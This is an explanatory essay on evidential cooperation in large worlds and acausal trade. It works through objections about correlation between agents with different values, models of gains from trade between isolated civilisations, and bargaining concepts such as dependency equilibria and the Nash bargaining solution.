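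Buhler also argues that correlations are fragile. Alice might respond differently to the case for ECL depending on her mood, or on who explained it to her. On an ambitious day, Buhler himself would work out the conditions for correlation, look for evidence that another agent met them, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume that the choices were uncorrelated, decide that checking wasn't worth his time, and defect. His choice might therefore tell him little about what even he would choose a week later.

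Fragile correlations alone don't defeat ECL in a large universe. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, but if it comes in degrees, moods might weaken Alice's correlation with everyone without changing the ratio. The objection becomes much stronger if correlations are so fragile that only near-copies of Alice in near-identical circumstances remain correlated with her, because near-copies share her values.

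Buhler also argues that even if some agents correlated with Alice have different values, those values may be nothing like what superrational agents in general want, because these agents came to resemble her by a few narrow routes. Predicting their values might take simulations detailed enough to follow every small accident in their histories, which could use more resources than the trade would gain her. Buhler concludes that Alice should assume ECL gives her no reason to change her plans until she finds evidence that it does. Otherwise she is more likely to be a "sucker", who gives up something for agents who do nothing in return.

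### Values as an input to the decision

Buhler considers his critique superseded by a better version of the same case from DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this undermines ECL as a guide to action for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences. He has since written that his argument "basically holds up", though he doesn't consider the subject especially important.

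"Much more" could mean a factor of two, which would leave cooperation worthwhile in the toy model, or a factor of ten, which wouldn't. Either could arise. Suppose, for example, that A cooperates only if it concludes both that ECL is sound and that ECL would be good for sculptures. All agents answer the first question the same way. Sculpture-lovers also agree on the second, but reef-lovers instead ask whether ECL would be good for reefs, and their answer is independent of A's.

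Let s be the probability that agents conclude that ECL is sound, and g the probability that a given group concludes that ECL would be good for its values. A's choice settles what other sculpture-lovers do, so its correlation with them is 1. Its correlation with reef-lovers is

g(1 − s) / (1 − sg).

If s is 0.5 and g is 0.9, this is about 0.82, and the ratio is only 1.2. If s is 0.9 and g is 0.5, it is about 0.09, and the ratio is 11. A has a 45% chance of cooperating in both cases. Correlation extends to agents with different values when agents are mainly unsure whether the general argument works. If they accept the argument but are unsure whether they would benefit, the correlation is mostly limited to agents with similar values.

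ECL's supporters face a difficulty. As agents with different values become more confident that the theory is right, more of their remaining doubt concerns their own circumstances, and they can infer less about one another from their own choices. The agents might avoid this by deciding on a general policy before considering how it would affect them.

### Influence an agent can use

Chi and Aldred call the link between similar agents' decisions "acausal influence", though it involves no causal effect. They warn that an agent may be able to use only a small part of it.

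Suppose you usually give to charity out of kindness. Kind people elsewhere resemble you, so your gift may be evidence that many of them give too, which is part of your total influence. Now suppose you decide whether to give by reasoning about this correlation. Your decision no longer comes from the same process as theirs, so if you kept your money, kind people who had never considered the correlation would still give. Your choice is now evidence mainly about others who reason about correlation, and only this smaller influence can give you a reason to act.

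The same restriction applies to civilisations. A might resemble billions of others in temperament, but its decision to act on ECL is evidence mainly about those that have considered something like ECL. If one in a thousand has done so, A's usable influence is at most about a thousandth of what the number of similar civilisations would suggest. That could still be a lot of influence in a large universe. The ratio between like-valued and other agents also wouldn't change if the restriction affected both equally.

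If interest in arguments for acausal trade tends to go with particular values, as the LessWrong surveys weakly suggest, an agent's usable influence would fall mostly on agents with similar values, with whom it has less to trade.

### Beliefs about correlation that nobody can check

The correlation between A's choice and B's depends on how likely B is to help if A helps and how likely B is to help if A doesn't. Only one of these conditions will come true, so if A helps by growing reefs, it can never find out what B would have done otherwise. Two agents could therefore predict every observable event equally well and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated.

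Such disagreements can prevent trades that both sides want. Suppose two agents can read each other's programs, but the programs are too complex to predict with certainty. The first considers committing to cooperate, but predicts from rules of thumb that the second would respond badly, so it doesn't commit. The second predicts that it would have reciprocated. Both defect, and because the first never made the commitment, neither discovers any error in its reasoning.

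Isolated civilisations have even less feedback. If A helps, it never discovers whether B did too, so it can't check its estimate of how likely B is to help, even for the action A actually took. Agents who could see the results might correct their mistakes by occasionally cooperating at random, but A and B never see the results.

Agents can test the rules of thumb behind these estimates on other cases. They can check how often similar programs give the same output, or how often people with similar training reach the same conclusion. The belief that a near-copy will probably do as you do should pass such tests anywhere. If a few rules like this cover most cases, distant civilisations may end up with similar estimates. If prediction keeps improving as agents add more specialised rules, their estimates may differ, because different sets of rules could predict everything anyone can check equally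 well. In either case, civilisations have to extrapolate from programs and people they can observe to agents they can't.

A also has to consider how much B thinks its own choice influences A's. Suppose helping lowers the helper's value by 1 and raises the other side's by 3, and A thinks its choice to help raises the probability that B helps by 0.5. A then expects to gain 0.5 by helping. If B thinks its own choice raises the probability that A helps by only 0.2, B expects to lose 0.4 by helping, so it won't help. Finnveden therefore argues in *Asymmetric ECL* that anyone looking for a policy that many agents would follow must estimate how much influence the others believe they have.

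With three agents, one can expect to gain by paying another whose choice she doesn't shift. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice believes that her choice shifts Bob's by 0.5 but doesn't shift Carol's. Bob believes the same about his influence on Carol, and Carol about hers on Alice. Alice sending money to Bob is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. Alice sending money to Carol is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so Alice expects to gain $0.50.

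Alice should therefore help the person who believes she can influence Alice, even though that isn't the person Alice believes she can influence. To apply this rule, a civilisation would need to know what distant strangers believe about a correlation that none of them can observe.

### What learning does to correlation

In Oesterheld's postal worker game, players lost their reason to cooperate once they could predict well what everyone else would do. Finnveden shows that whether civilisations lose this reason by studying one another depends on what they learn.

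Suppose A could learn some fact e, such as whether B's method of reasoning resembles its own. Let d be A's current correlation with B, and d(e) the correlation after it learns e. If A's own choice doesn't affect how likely e is, then

Σ P(e) × d(e) = d,

where the sum runs over everything A might find out. The estimate may rise or fall, but A can't expect it to fall on average.

B's actual choice is a different kind of fact, because A's choice does affect how likely it is. If A learned that B had helped, the probability that B helped would be 1 whatever A did, and the correlation would be zero. Learning about something that resulted from B's choice can have a similar effect. A can't receive such information from beyond the horizon, but a theory that predicted B's choice almost perfectly, without assuming anything about A's, would reduce the correlation almost as much.

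Learning about methods of reasoning can make a trade possible. In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob can each run an easy test that will show whether the correlation between them is 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose the two results are equally likely, and helping takes 1 unit of value from the helper and gives the other person 3. The average correlation is 0.3, so each would lose 0.1 on average by helping without the test. If both run the test and help only when the result is 0.5, each gains 0.25 on average.

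Learning may also change which agents someone is correlated with. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent who could choose how its future self would decide would want that self to help agents correlated with the original decision, even if the future self was correlated with others. A civilisation that expected to learn a lot might therefore commit early to a rule about whom to help, and leave its successors to find out which agents the rule covers.

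Alice should help whoever can influence her, so she has reason to investigate who can influence her, but little reason to investigate whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this implication "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. The problem disappears when influence is symmetrical, because both investigations then have the same answer.

### Evidence that could change the estimate

Researchers could estimate a rough version of the ratio in people by giving participants with different values the same argument about cooperation in one-shot dilemmas and checking whether it changed their decisions in similar ways. If the effects were similar among people who share values but unrelated between people who don't, that would support Buhler and DiGiovanni. Repeating the experiment with the same people on different days would show how stable their decisions are.

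Such results would need careful interpretation because, as in the smoking lesion case, frequencies in a group may differ from the probabilities that an agent should use. Strong correlations between the decisions of people with different values might also reflect a common human biology and culture that aliens would lack.

Artificial agents would allow a cleaner comparison. An experimenter could give identical systems different goals, give the same goal to systems with different designs and training, and see which change made their decisions differ more. If goals mattered little but design and training mattered a lot, cooperation between agents with different values would look feasible for related systems but doubtful for unrelated ones. Strong correlation between systems that differed in both respects would be the best support for ECL available on Earth, although humans would still have designed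 all the systems.

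## Where the gains come from and how large they are

Even perfectly correlated agents may have nothing to gain from cooperating. If A had to give up one sculpture for every reef it grew, and B one reef for every sculpture, helping each other would leave them neither better nor worse off. Both civilisations gain in the original example only because each is three times better at making what the other wants.

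Treutlein gives a general test for whether two regions can do better. It compares how much of one agent's good each region must give up to produce slightly more of the other's. If the amounts differ, each region can produce more of the good that takes less sacrifice there than in the other region, and both agents can gain. The exception is when each region already produces only that good. The amounts can differ because returns diminish or because the regions themselves differ. Agents can also gain by making something that more than one of them values.

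### Diminishing returns

Suppose A and B are now equally good at making sculptures and reefs, but each extra sculpture or reef in a region adds less than the one before. Each region has 1 unit of resources, and each civilisation's utility is the sum of the square roots of what the two regions spend on its good:

utility = √(own region's spending) + √(other region's spending)

The numbers are invented to make the gain easy to calculate. If each civilisation works only for itself, each gets √1 + √0 = 1. If both divide their resources equally between their own goals and the other's, each gets √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. Either one would need twice its resources to do as well alone.

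The gain exists because returns diminish within each region but not across regions. If A cared about the square root of total spending on sculptures everywhere, it would get 1 either way. Conservationists are more promising partners. Protecting most of a region's species may be fairly cheap, but protecting the last few is very expensive, so someone who wants species to survive everywhere gains a lot if each region does the cheap part. *Universes can specialize*, a web post about trade between universes, mentions the stranger case of people who want one small structure in each of many universes.

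The first bit of help benefits the recipient far more than it hurts the helper. If A moves 1% of its resources from sculptures to reefs, it loses 0.005 and B gains 0.1, which is twenty times as much. Treutlein connects this with Robin Hanson's "marginal charity". An agent that has pursued only its own values can start helping others while losing almost nothing. How much it should help depends on how quickly its losses grow, and Treutlein also draws a case in which they grow so quickly that hardly any trade is worthwhile.

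Only one side needs to have diminishing returns. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is simply the total that the two of them spend on her good. Bob's is √(2x) + √(2y), where x is what Alice spends on his good and y is what he spends on it himself. Working alone, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spent 2 units on Bob's good and the rest on Alice's, she would get 8 + 3 = 11 and he would get 2 + 2 = 4. (Other divisions would also leave both better off, and choosing among them is a bargaining problem.)

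### When the partner may not reciprocate

A can't be sure that B will do its part. Suppose B certainly exists, but gives the same share as A only with probability q, and otherwise gives nothing. If A gives a share s of its resources, its expected utility is

√(1 − s) + q√s.

This is greatest when s = q²/(1 + q²), and it then equals √(1 + q²).

| Probability q | Best share to give | Expected utility | Expected utility if A gives half regardless |
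|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.118 | 1.061 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.031 | 0.884 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.005 | 0.778 |

In the original game, A's help had to raise the probability of B's help by more than 1/3. Here there is no threshold, and A should give something no matter how unlikely B is to reciprocate, because the first bit of help takes so little from A. But the gain quickly becomes trivial as reciprocation becomes less likely. At q = 0.1, the trade is worth as much to A as having 1% more resources, so A would lose overall if finding out what B wanted used more than about 1% of A's resources.

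Stuart Armstrong called this effect the "double decrease". When B is less likely to reciprocate, A expects less in return for what it gives, so it gives less. B has the same doubts about A and also gives less. When q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of five, the gain falls from 0.118 to 0.005, a factor of more than twenty. Anything that makes traders less sure of one another therefore reduces trade more than proportionally.

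The same formula applies when there are many agents on both sides. If the two groups are equal in size, q is A's correlation with reef-lovers divided by its correlation with other sculpture-lovers. In the toy model from Nguyen and Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, cooperation stopped being worthwhile once an agent's correlation with like-valued agents was about three times its correlation with the others. With square-root returns, cooperation is always worthwhile, but when the correlation with like-valued agents is ten times as strong, A should give only 1% of its resources and gains about half a percent. Under these returns, the objection that correlation is mostly limited to agents with similar values would show that A has little reason to care about other values, but not that A should ignore them.

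### How quickly returns diminish

Treutlein calculates the gains in a large population with two equally common types of agent, where each agent may think that others are more likely to share its values. The table compares square-root returns with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Gain with logarithmic returns, a billion units |
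|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The square-root column follows √(1 + q²) − 1, where q is now the probability of the other type divided by the probability of one's own. It again shows the double decrease. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to q.

An agent that has a billion units of resources and spends a tenth of them on something still gets 89% of the utility of spending them all. An agent that gives away a tenth of its resources therefore provides most of the benefit it could ever provide, and loses little utility itself. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where getting the gains from trade at all matters far more than getting a larger share of them.

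The percentages depend on where the utility scale sets zero. In the logarithmic model, utility is zero when a region spends one unit on the good. An agent working alone would need 250 million times as many resources to match the 93% gain, mainly because it has so little use for more resources at home.

The gains in the table shrink because agents of each type expect others to be like themselves. Having rare values doesn't reduce the gains in the same way. If everyone agrees that three quarters of all agents are of one type and a quarter are of the other, the common type goes from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type from 0.25 to 0.39. Treutlein gets these figures with square-root returns and a particular bargaining rule.

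### Comparative advantage

If A's values are linear, so that the thousandth sculpture matters as much as the first, A has no diminishing returns to give it a reason to trade. It can still gain if regions differ in what they can make. This is the usual economic case for specialisation, which CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* illustrates with Cambodia exporting gold and knitwear while Singapore exports integrated circuits. A region has a comparative advantage in reefs if it gives up fewer sculptures for each reef than another region does. Isolated regions can't ship goods to each other, but they don't need to if their inhabitants only want the goods to exist.

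In the two-region example, let c be the number of units of the other civilisation's good that a region can make with the resources needed for one unit of its own. In the original game, c was 3. If values are linear, both civilisations should work entirely for each other whenever c is greater than 1, and each gets a value of c. With square-root returns, each should give the other a share c/(1 + c) of its resources, and each gets a value of √(1 + c). For c = 3, each gives three quarters of its resources and gets 2, compared with 1.414 when the regions were equally good at making both goods.

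Regions in different bubble universes may have different physical laws, so something impossible in one could be easy in another. Civilisations may also have different resources, such as a great deal of empty space or dense sources of energy. A civilisation with many quarrelsome neighbours can do a lot for distant agents who value peace or cultural diversity, while one with no neighbours can build undisturbed. *Universes can specialize* adds that agents may disagree about how much different universes matter, in which case each could receive help in the places it cares about most.

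The largest of these differences are also the most speculative. Galaxies beyond our horizon presumably follow the same physical laws as ours, and radically different physics would require something like bubble universes, whose existence is conjecture. A civilisation confined to one planetary system might have unusual materials, but one that controlled millions of galaxies would have much the same mix as any other of that size. Civilisations that large could still differ in their neighbours and history.

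Civilisations may also be best at producing what they want. A species that evolved in warm seas might love reefs for that reason, and it would have the seas to grow them in. If c were 1/3, civilisations with linear values wouldn't trade, but those with square-root returns would each still give a quarter of their resources and get a value of 1.155.

Oesterheld gives two further reasons to expect this pattern. Agents have more practice at pursuing their own goals, and they know more precisely what those goals are. But he thinks people today rarely have a strong comparative advantage in serving their own values, because people with different goals need many of the same things, such as money and political influence. This argument is most convincing while agents are still gathering resources. Once they start spending those resources on reefs or sculptures, how well they know what the other side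 wants matters again.

### Goods that serve several values

Two agents with linear values can gain even if their regions are identical, as long as one thing can satisfy both. Oesterheld points out that the citizens of a society can be both happy and virtuous, though some goods can't be combined, such as paperclips and staples. Suppose A and B design a glass sculpture that coral can grow on, and each values it 80% as much as what it would otherwise have made. If both make these sculptures, each gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 instead of 1. Both would gain from any design that each values at more than 50%. With square-root returns, each would get 1.79 from the sculptures, compared with 1.414 from dividing resources between separate goods.

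Gains of this kind are limited, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a research note about cooperation over shared values. Suppose one person controls a galaxy and cares about pleasure, while another controls a galaxy and cares about freedom. If they discovered a kind of society that gave each of them 99.999% of the value they could get from both galaxies, each would still have just under twice as much value as before. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values, and Forethought doubts that such a thing usually exists.

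The limit of two assumes that both galaxies are equally useful to both people. In the original game, A and B also have linear values, but they triple their utility because each controls a region better suited to producing the good the other wants. If another universe were a thousand times better than yours at producing what you want, two traders could gain far more than a factor of two.

### Goods that everyone values a little

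Forethought mainly considers what happens when people switch from producing what only they want to producing something everyone wants at least slightly. It imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else. The value of both goods grows linearly with the amount produced.

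If everyone fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves, each gets one galaxy's worth of what they want most. If everyone produces the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as valuable:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, including people who care very little about the shared good.

If N people each value a consensus good at a fraction m of their own idiosyncratic good, they gain from switching when Nm is greater than 1. With two people, m must exceed one half, as it did for the sculpture with coral on it, but as N grows, m can be much smaller. In another of Forethought's examples, people value their idiosyncratic goods five billion times as much as the consensus good, so at least five billion people have to take part. The advantage over hybrid goods is that people only need to find something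 everyone values a little, rather than a design that is nearly ideal for everyone.

In a large universe, a civilisation could have far more than a million partners of this kind. Forethought argues that under ECL, what matters is the ratio

(correlated agents who share your consensus values) / (correlated agents who share your idiosyncratic values).

If you spend a dollar on the consensus good, that is evidence that everyone in the top group does too, and you value what all of them produce. If you spend it on your idiosyncratic good, you value only what the bottom group produces. Forethought suggests that the ratio could exceed 10³⁰, though its authors disagree about how closely people's values are tied to the way they make decisions, and therefore about how large the ratio is.

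Each agent should count in proportion to how strongly its choice is correlated with yours. Suppose a million correlated agents share your consensus values and a hundred of them also share your idiosyncratic values, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. If your choice were ten times better evidence about those hundred than about the rest, the weighted ratio would fall to about 1,000 to 1. Switching to the consensus good would still be worthwhile for anyone who valued it more than a thousandth as much as their idiosyncratic good. A tenfold difference of this kind made cooperation a loss in Nguyen and Aldred's model, where each helper's effort was divided among many values. A consensus good doesn't have to be divided, because each unit counts for everybody.

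A good that a large minority values strongly can produce larger gains than one that everyone values. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as a good that all humanity values, cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists to benefit the nation is worth ten times as much to that person as cooperating with ten billion people on the shared good. Under ECL, civilisations might likewise put their resources into goods that a large minority values strongly.

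### How much depends on linear values

The thousandfold gain requires people to keep wanting more of the consensus good at the same rate. Suppose 100 people each have 1 unit of resources, and each values the consensus good a tenth as much as their own. If their values are linear, switching makes everyone ten times better off. Now suppose that each person's utility is

√(spending on their own good) + 0.1 × √(everyone's spending on the consensus good).

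Without coordination, the agents spend almost nothing on the consensus good, and each gets 1.01. Under the best joint plan, everyone spends half on each good and gets 1.414. The gain is now only 40%, because returns to the consensus good diminish as the group's total spending on it rises.

Forethought thinks linear values are fairly likely to matter in the long run, because very wealthy people would soon satisfy any desires that can be satisfied and would then spend most of their money on whatever they want without limit. But it describes itself as "massively uncertain" about future preferences, and gives cases in which its conclusions fail.

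Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever its price. Someone who gives 5% of their income to charity may still give 5% after learning that certain charities do a hundred times as much good. Forethought thinks people today behave similarly. Cooperation makes consensus goods cheaper in effect, because when one person contributes a dollar, everyone else does too, but these people wouldn't spend a larger share of their resources on them.

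Others may want only a limited amount of their idiosyncratic good. Suppose ten people each want one unit of their own good, and value a unit of the consensus good a twentieth as much. If all ten gave up their own unit to fund the consensus good, each would lose 1 and gain only 10 × 1/20 = 0.5, so none would agree to it. Each would keep one unit for their own good and spend everything else on the consensus good, without needing to cooperate. If they had 100 units between them, 90 would go to the consensus good, compared with 99 if one of them owned everything. Spreading resources among more people would therefore slightly reduce spending on what they all value.

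### When there is nothing to gain

Two civilisations have nothing to trade if their values are identical or exactly opposed. If their values are identical, each already does what the other wants. If they are exactly opposed, as when A wants as many sculptures as possible and B wants as few as possible, every change that helps one harms the other.

Agents whose values partly conflict can also gain by spending less on opposing each other. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that charities for and against gun control could agree to "cancel" some of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support. In the two-region example, suppose the civilisations each spend half their resources promoting opposite views on some third question, so that their efforts cancel out. Both could spend that half on sculptures or reefs instead, without changing the balance between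 the two views.

Civilisations whose values are unrelated may also have nothing to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule different universes, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If their values are linear and both products are equally easy to make in both universes, every ton the queen turns into staples gives the king exactly what she loses. They value nothing else, so no consensus good can help them either. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, since most resources are better suited to some goals than to others. Some gain is therefore likely, but it will be small if the differences in suitability are small.

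Dividing resources can make both sides worse off. In another version of the story, each ruler becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make, so it is better for each to concentrate on one product. If utility in the two-region example were the sum of the squares, instead of the square roots, of what each region spends, dividing everything equally would reduce each civilisation's utility from 1 to 0.5.

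### Whether universes should specialise

*Universes can specialize* argues that each universe should mostly produce what it is best at making compared with other universes. If ours were unusually good at making things that distant agents want, which the post calls "diamonds", we would fill most of it with diamonds, whatever our own preferences. In return, other universes would produce what we want more efficiently than we could. The post treats specialization as a more important source of gains than goods that serve several values at once.

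The two-region example supports this conclusion if values are linear, because each civilisation should then devote its whole region to the other's good as soon as c exceeds 1. With square-root returns, the best share is c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c is 3 and 99% when c is 100. Ordinary economies also specialise only partly when production becomes harder as it expands. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a country with a comparative advantage in trucks makes more of them once it can trade, but still makes 7,000 boats a year alongside 7,000 trucks.

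Diminishing returns prevent complete specialisation only if they apply within each region. If A cared about the square root of total spending on sculptures everywhere, it would lose nothing if all of them were in B's region. The values that make trade between identical regions worthwhile are therefore those that give each region a reason to produce a mixture.

Making a good that serves both sets of values could also beat specialisation. Suppose each region can make a hybrid that gives each civilisation 80% of what it would get if the region made only that civilisation's preferred good. With linear values and c = 3, each civilisation gets 0.8 from its own region and 2.4 from the other, for a total of 3.2, compared with 3 under complete specialisation. In general, the hybrid is better if it gives each civilisation more than a fraction c/(1 + c) of what its preferred good would. At c = 100,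 that fraction is just over 99%.

The case for specialising therefore depends on how much universes differ and how compatible people's values are. Experts whom the author consulted gave brief, informal answers that partly reflect this. Anthony DiGiovanni described producing what you have a comparative advantage in as roughly the baseline policy for acausal trade, though other considerations might lead you to depart from it. Emery Cooper expected that goods serving several values would matter a great deal, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible, but also thought that universes with different physical laws might specialise heavily. For regions that share our physics, c may not be large enough to rule out hybrids. It might be large enough for universes with very different physics, but a civilisation would then have to work out which goods take few resources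 to produce under laws it has never observed.

The comparison with a market may also be wrong, according to the post. Civilisations might all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities instead of exchanging particular goods. With linear values, each universe would still make only the one thing that added most to the sum. But many universes might then make the same thing, and agents who wanted something else could get very little unless the weights prevented it.

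The post suggests that if a tenth of universes were far better than the rest at making most goods, the other nine tenths might mostly serve people with unusual wishes, such as wanting a whole small universe arranged in a particular way.

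## Agreeing on terms without negotiation

Civilisations A and B may both be willing to trade without knowing how much each should give. If their regions are equally good at making both goods, and returns grow with the square root of the resources spent, they do best when each gives half its resources. The symmetry makes that answer easy to find. Real civilisations would differ in their resources, abilities and goals. If A can do six times as much for B as B can do for A, it may no longer seem right for each to give half. They can't discuss it, so each has to work out terms that the other will also arrive at.

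### Why ordinary equilibria contain no trade

Trade cannot be a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its choice alone, if utilities are *additively separable*, meaning that each agent's total utility is the sum of contributions from each region. A's total is then what A makes for itself plus what B makes for it. A controls only the first part, so whatever B does, A gains by moving resources back to sculptures. Treutlein proves that in a model of ECL with separable utilities, every agent in a Nash equilibrium pursues only its own values in its own region.

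Game theorists also use the *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices may depend on one another, for instance through a shared signal. It doesn't help here, because it still requires that no player could gain by changing its choice while the others' choices stay the same, and A could always gain that way.

### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a different concept in 2003 to make sense of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as *Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which no player has a better action available, judged by conditional expected utility:

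E[uᵢ | aᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ | aᵢ′]

for every player i, every action aᵢ that has positive probability, and every alternative aᵢ′. To check a Nash equilibrium, you hold the other players' behaviour fixed. To check a dependency equilibrium, you work out what each player should expect of the others given each action it might take.

In the original game of sculptures and reefs, these probabilities form a dependency equilibrium:

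| | B helps A | B helps itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps B** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **A helps itself** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If A helps, B helps with probability 2/3, so A expects 2/3 × 3 = 2. If A works for itself, B helps with probability 1/3, so A expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Neither action is better, and the same holds for B.

Certainty that both agents will help is also a dependency equilibrium. Suppose A and B believe that they will almost certainly both help, and that otherwise neither will. Each then expects a payoff of 3 from helping and 1 from not helping. As the chance that neither helps shrinks to zero, this belief approaches certainty that both help. Spohn defines the equilibrium as such a limit because a player who is certain to help has no defined expectation about what would happen if it didn't. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that under a slightly stricter definition,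 some Nash equilibria would no longer count as dependency equilibria.

The probabilities in the table describe beliefs. If A and B instead randomised separately, their choices would be independent, and Treutlein shows that only Nash equilibria would remain. Something therefore has to make their choices depend on each other. Spohn had in mind earlier causal contact between the players. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) can reproduce every dependency equilibrium in its own framework, but only by adding a device that correlates the players' choices. Isolated civilisations have neither, so the dependence has to come from their similarity, which Treutlein suggests treating as an abstract common cause.

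Even perfect correlation doesn't always make cooperation an equilibrium. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to have either of two sets of values. A cooperative act is worth 2 to each set, while a selfish act is worth 3 to the player's own set and nothing to the other. With one other player, cooperation has an expected value of 4 and selfishness 4.5, because the other player may share the same values. With ten others, cooperation has an expected value of 22 and selfishness 18.

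### Too many equilibria

Treutlein extends Spohn's folk theorem, which is named for its resemblance to well-known results about repeated games. Under the extended theorem, any plan that leaves every agent at least as well off as in a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

The proof constructs beliefs under which each agent expects the others to follow the plan if it does, and to pursue their own values if it does anything else. Following the plan then has the highest conditional expected utility, since deviating leads at best to the Nash outcome.

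This leaves a very wide range of plans. In the original game with linear values, suppose A works entirely for B. B could put all its effort into sculptures, which gives each of them 3, or only a third, which gives A 1 and B about 3.67. Both plans qualify, as do all those in between and the reverse plans that favour A. Other games have this problem too. According to *Nash conditional independence curve* (2022), the set of dependency equilibria typically has many dimensions. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a smaller set, using a graph that specifies which players' choices depend on one another, but civilisations beyond the horizon don't know that graph.

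The proof can also rely on strange beliefs. In the plan that favours B, B must believe that if it gave slightly more than a third, A would stop helping altogether. But if A and B reason alike, B being more generous should normally be evidence that A will be more generous too. The theorem shows only that such beliefs can be consistent, not that reasonable agents would hold them. Treutlein similarly concludes that the concept does little to narrow down what agents should believe about one another, and adds that it assumes they all share the same beliefs to begin with.

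### One weighted sum for everyone

Some of these plans waste resources. A good compromise should at least be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Oesterheld argues that Pareto optimality requires all cooperators to maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

In the case with square-root returns, suppose that each civilisation counts its own utility twice as much as the other's. Each then gives 20% of its resources and gets a utility of about 1.342, compared with 1.414 if both use equal weights. At 20%, moving slightly more of A's resources to reefs would help B twice as much as it hurt A, and the reverse is true in B's region. Both would therefore gain if both gave more, and this remains true until their weights agree.

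Oesterheld was only moderately confident in the general claim and had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved it for separable utilities, if each region can shift smoothly between producing one agent's good and another's. When the options are discrete, different weights can lead to the same choice. In the original game, for example, A could count its own utility almost three times as much as B's and still prefer making three reefs to one sculpture.

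A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a sum. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever all the parties do, it must amount to maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. If those utilities are separable across regions, the sum is too, and each civilisation can maximise its own region's part without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

The ECL result requires everyone to use the same weights, but every Pareto-optimal plan corresponds to some set of weights, including plans that give nearly everything to one party. A commenter on Critch's *acausal normalcy* therefore goes too far in inferring from ECL that there is one optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it forgoes gains.

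### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are meaningful only if the agents' utilities share a scale. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 100 leaves A's preferences unchanged, but it would make A dominate an unweighted sum.

One remedy is to rescale each agent's utility so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do better without a deal. A millionaire who compromised on these terms with a beggar would devote half her fortune to his wishes and get very little back. The method also works badly for someone who cares mostly about a rarely attainable state of the world, because ordinary choices barely change his score and the compromise usually favours somebody else.

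Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He admits that this is underspecified, because it is unclear what to measure the gain against and whether values backed by more resources should gain more. He considers *variance normalisation* promising. It rescales utilities so that each agent's utility has the same variance across the possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives everyone the same voting power.

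Treutlein rejects this method because it can also leave someone worse off than they would be without a deal. In the example, maximising the normalised sum takes 1 from the first player and gives 3 to the second. But the second player has no way to benefit the first, so no rule could have produced a deal that both wanted.

The same thing can happen when a good deal does exist. Suppose A can still make three reefs with the effort of one sculpture, but B can make only half a sculpture with the effort of one reef. If all four outcomes count equally, the standard deviation of A's utility is about 0.56 and B's is about 1.58. Dividing by these gives the last column.

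| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works for itself | 1 | 1 | 2.42 |
| Only A helps | 0 | 4 | 2.53 |
| Only B helps | 1.5 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Both help | 0.5 | 3 | 2.79 |

The normalised sum is highest when both help, but A then gets half of what it would get alone. Both could gain if B instead worked entirely on sculptures and A spent between a third and a half of its effort on reefs. The result also depends on counting the four outcomes equally, which strangers would have to agree to do.

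### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein recommends choosing the outcome directly and working out the weights afterwards, if anyone needs them. The leading candidate is the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. You take each party's gain over the *disagreement point*, the outcome that would follow without a deal, and choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of these gains:

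(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Nobody can end up worse off than at the disagreement point. The units of utility don't affect the result, because multiplying A's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the best outcome unchanged.

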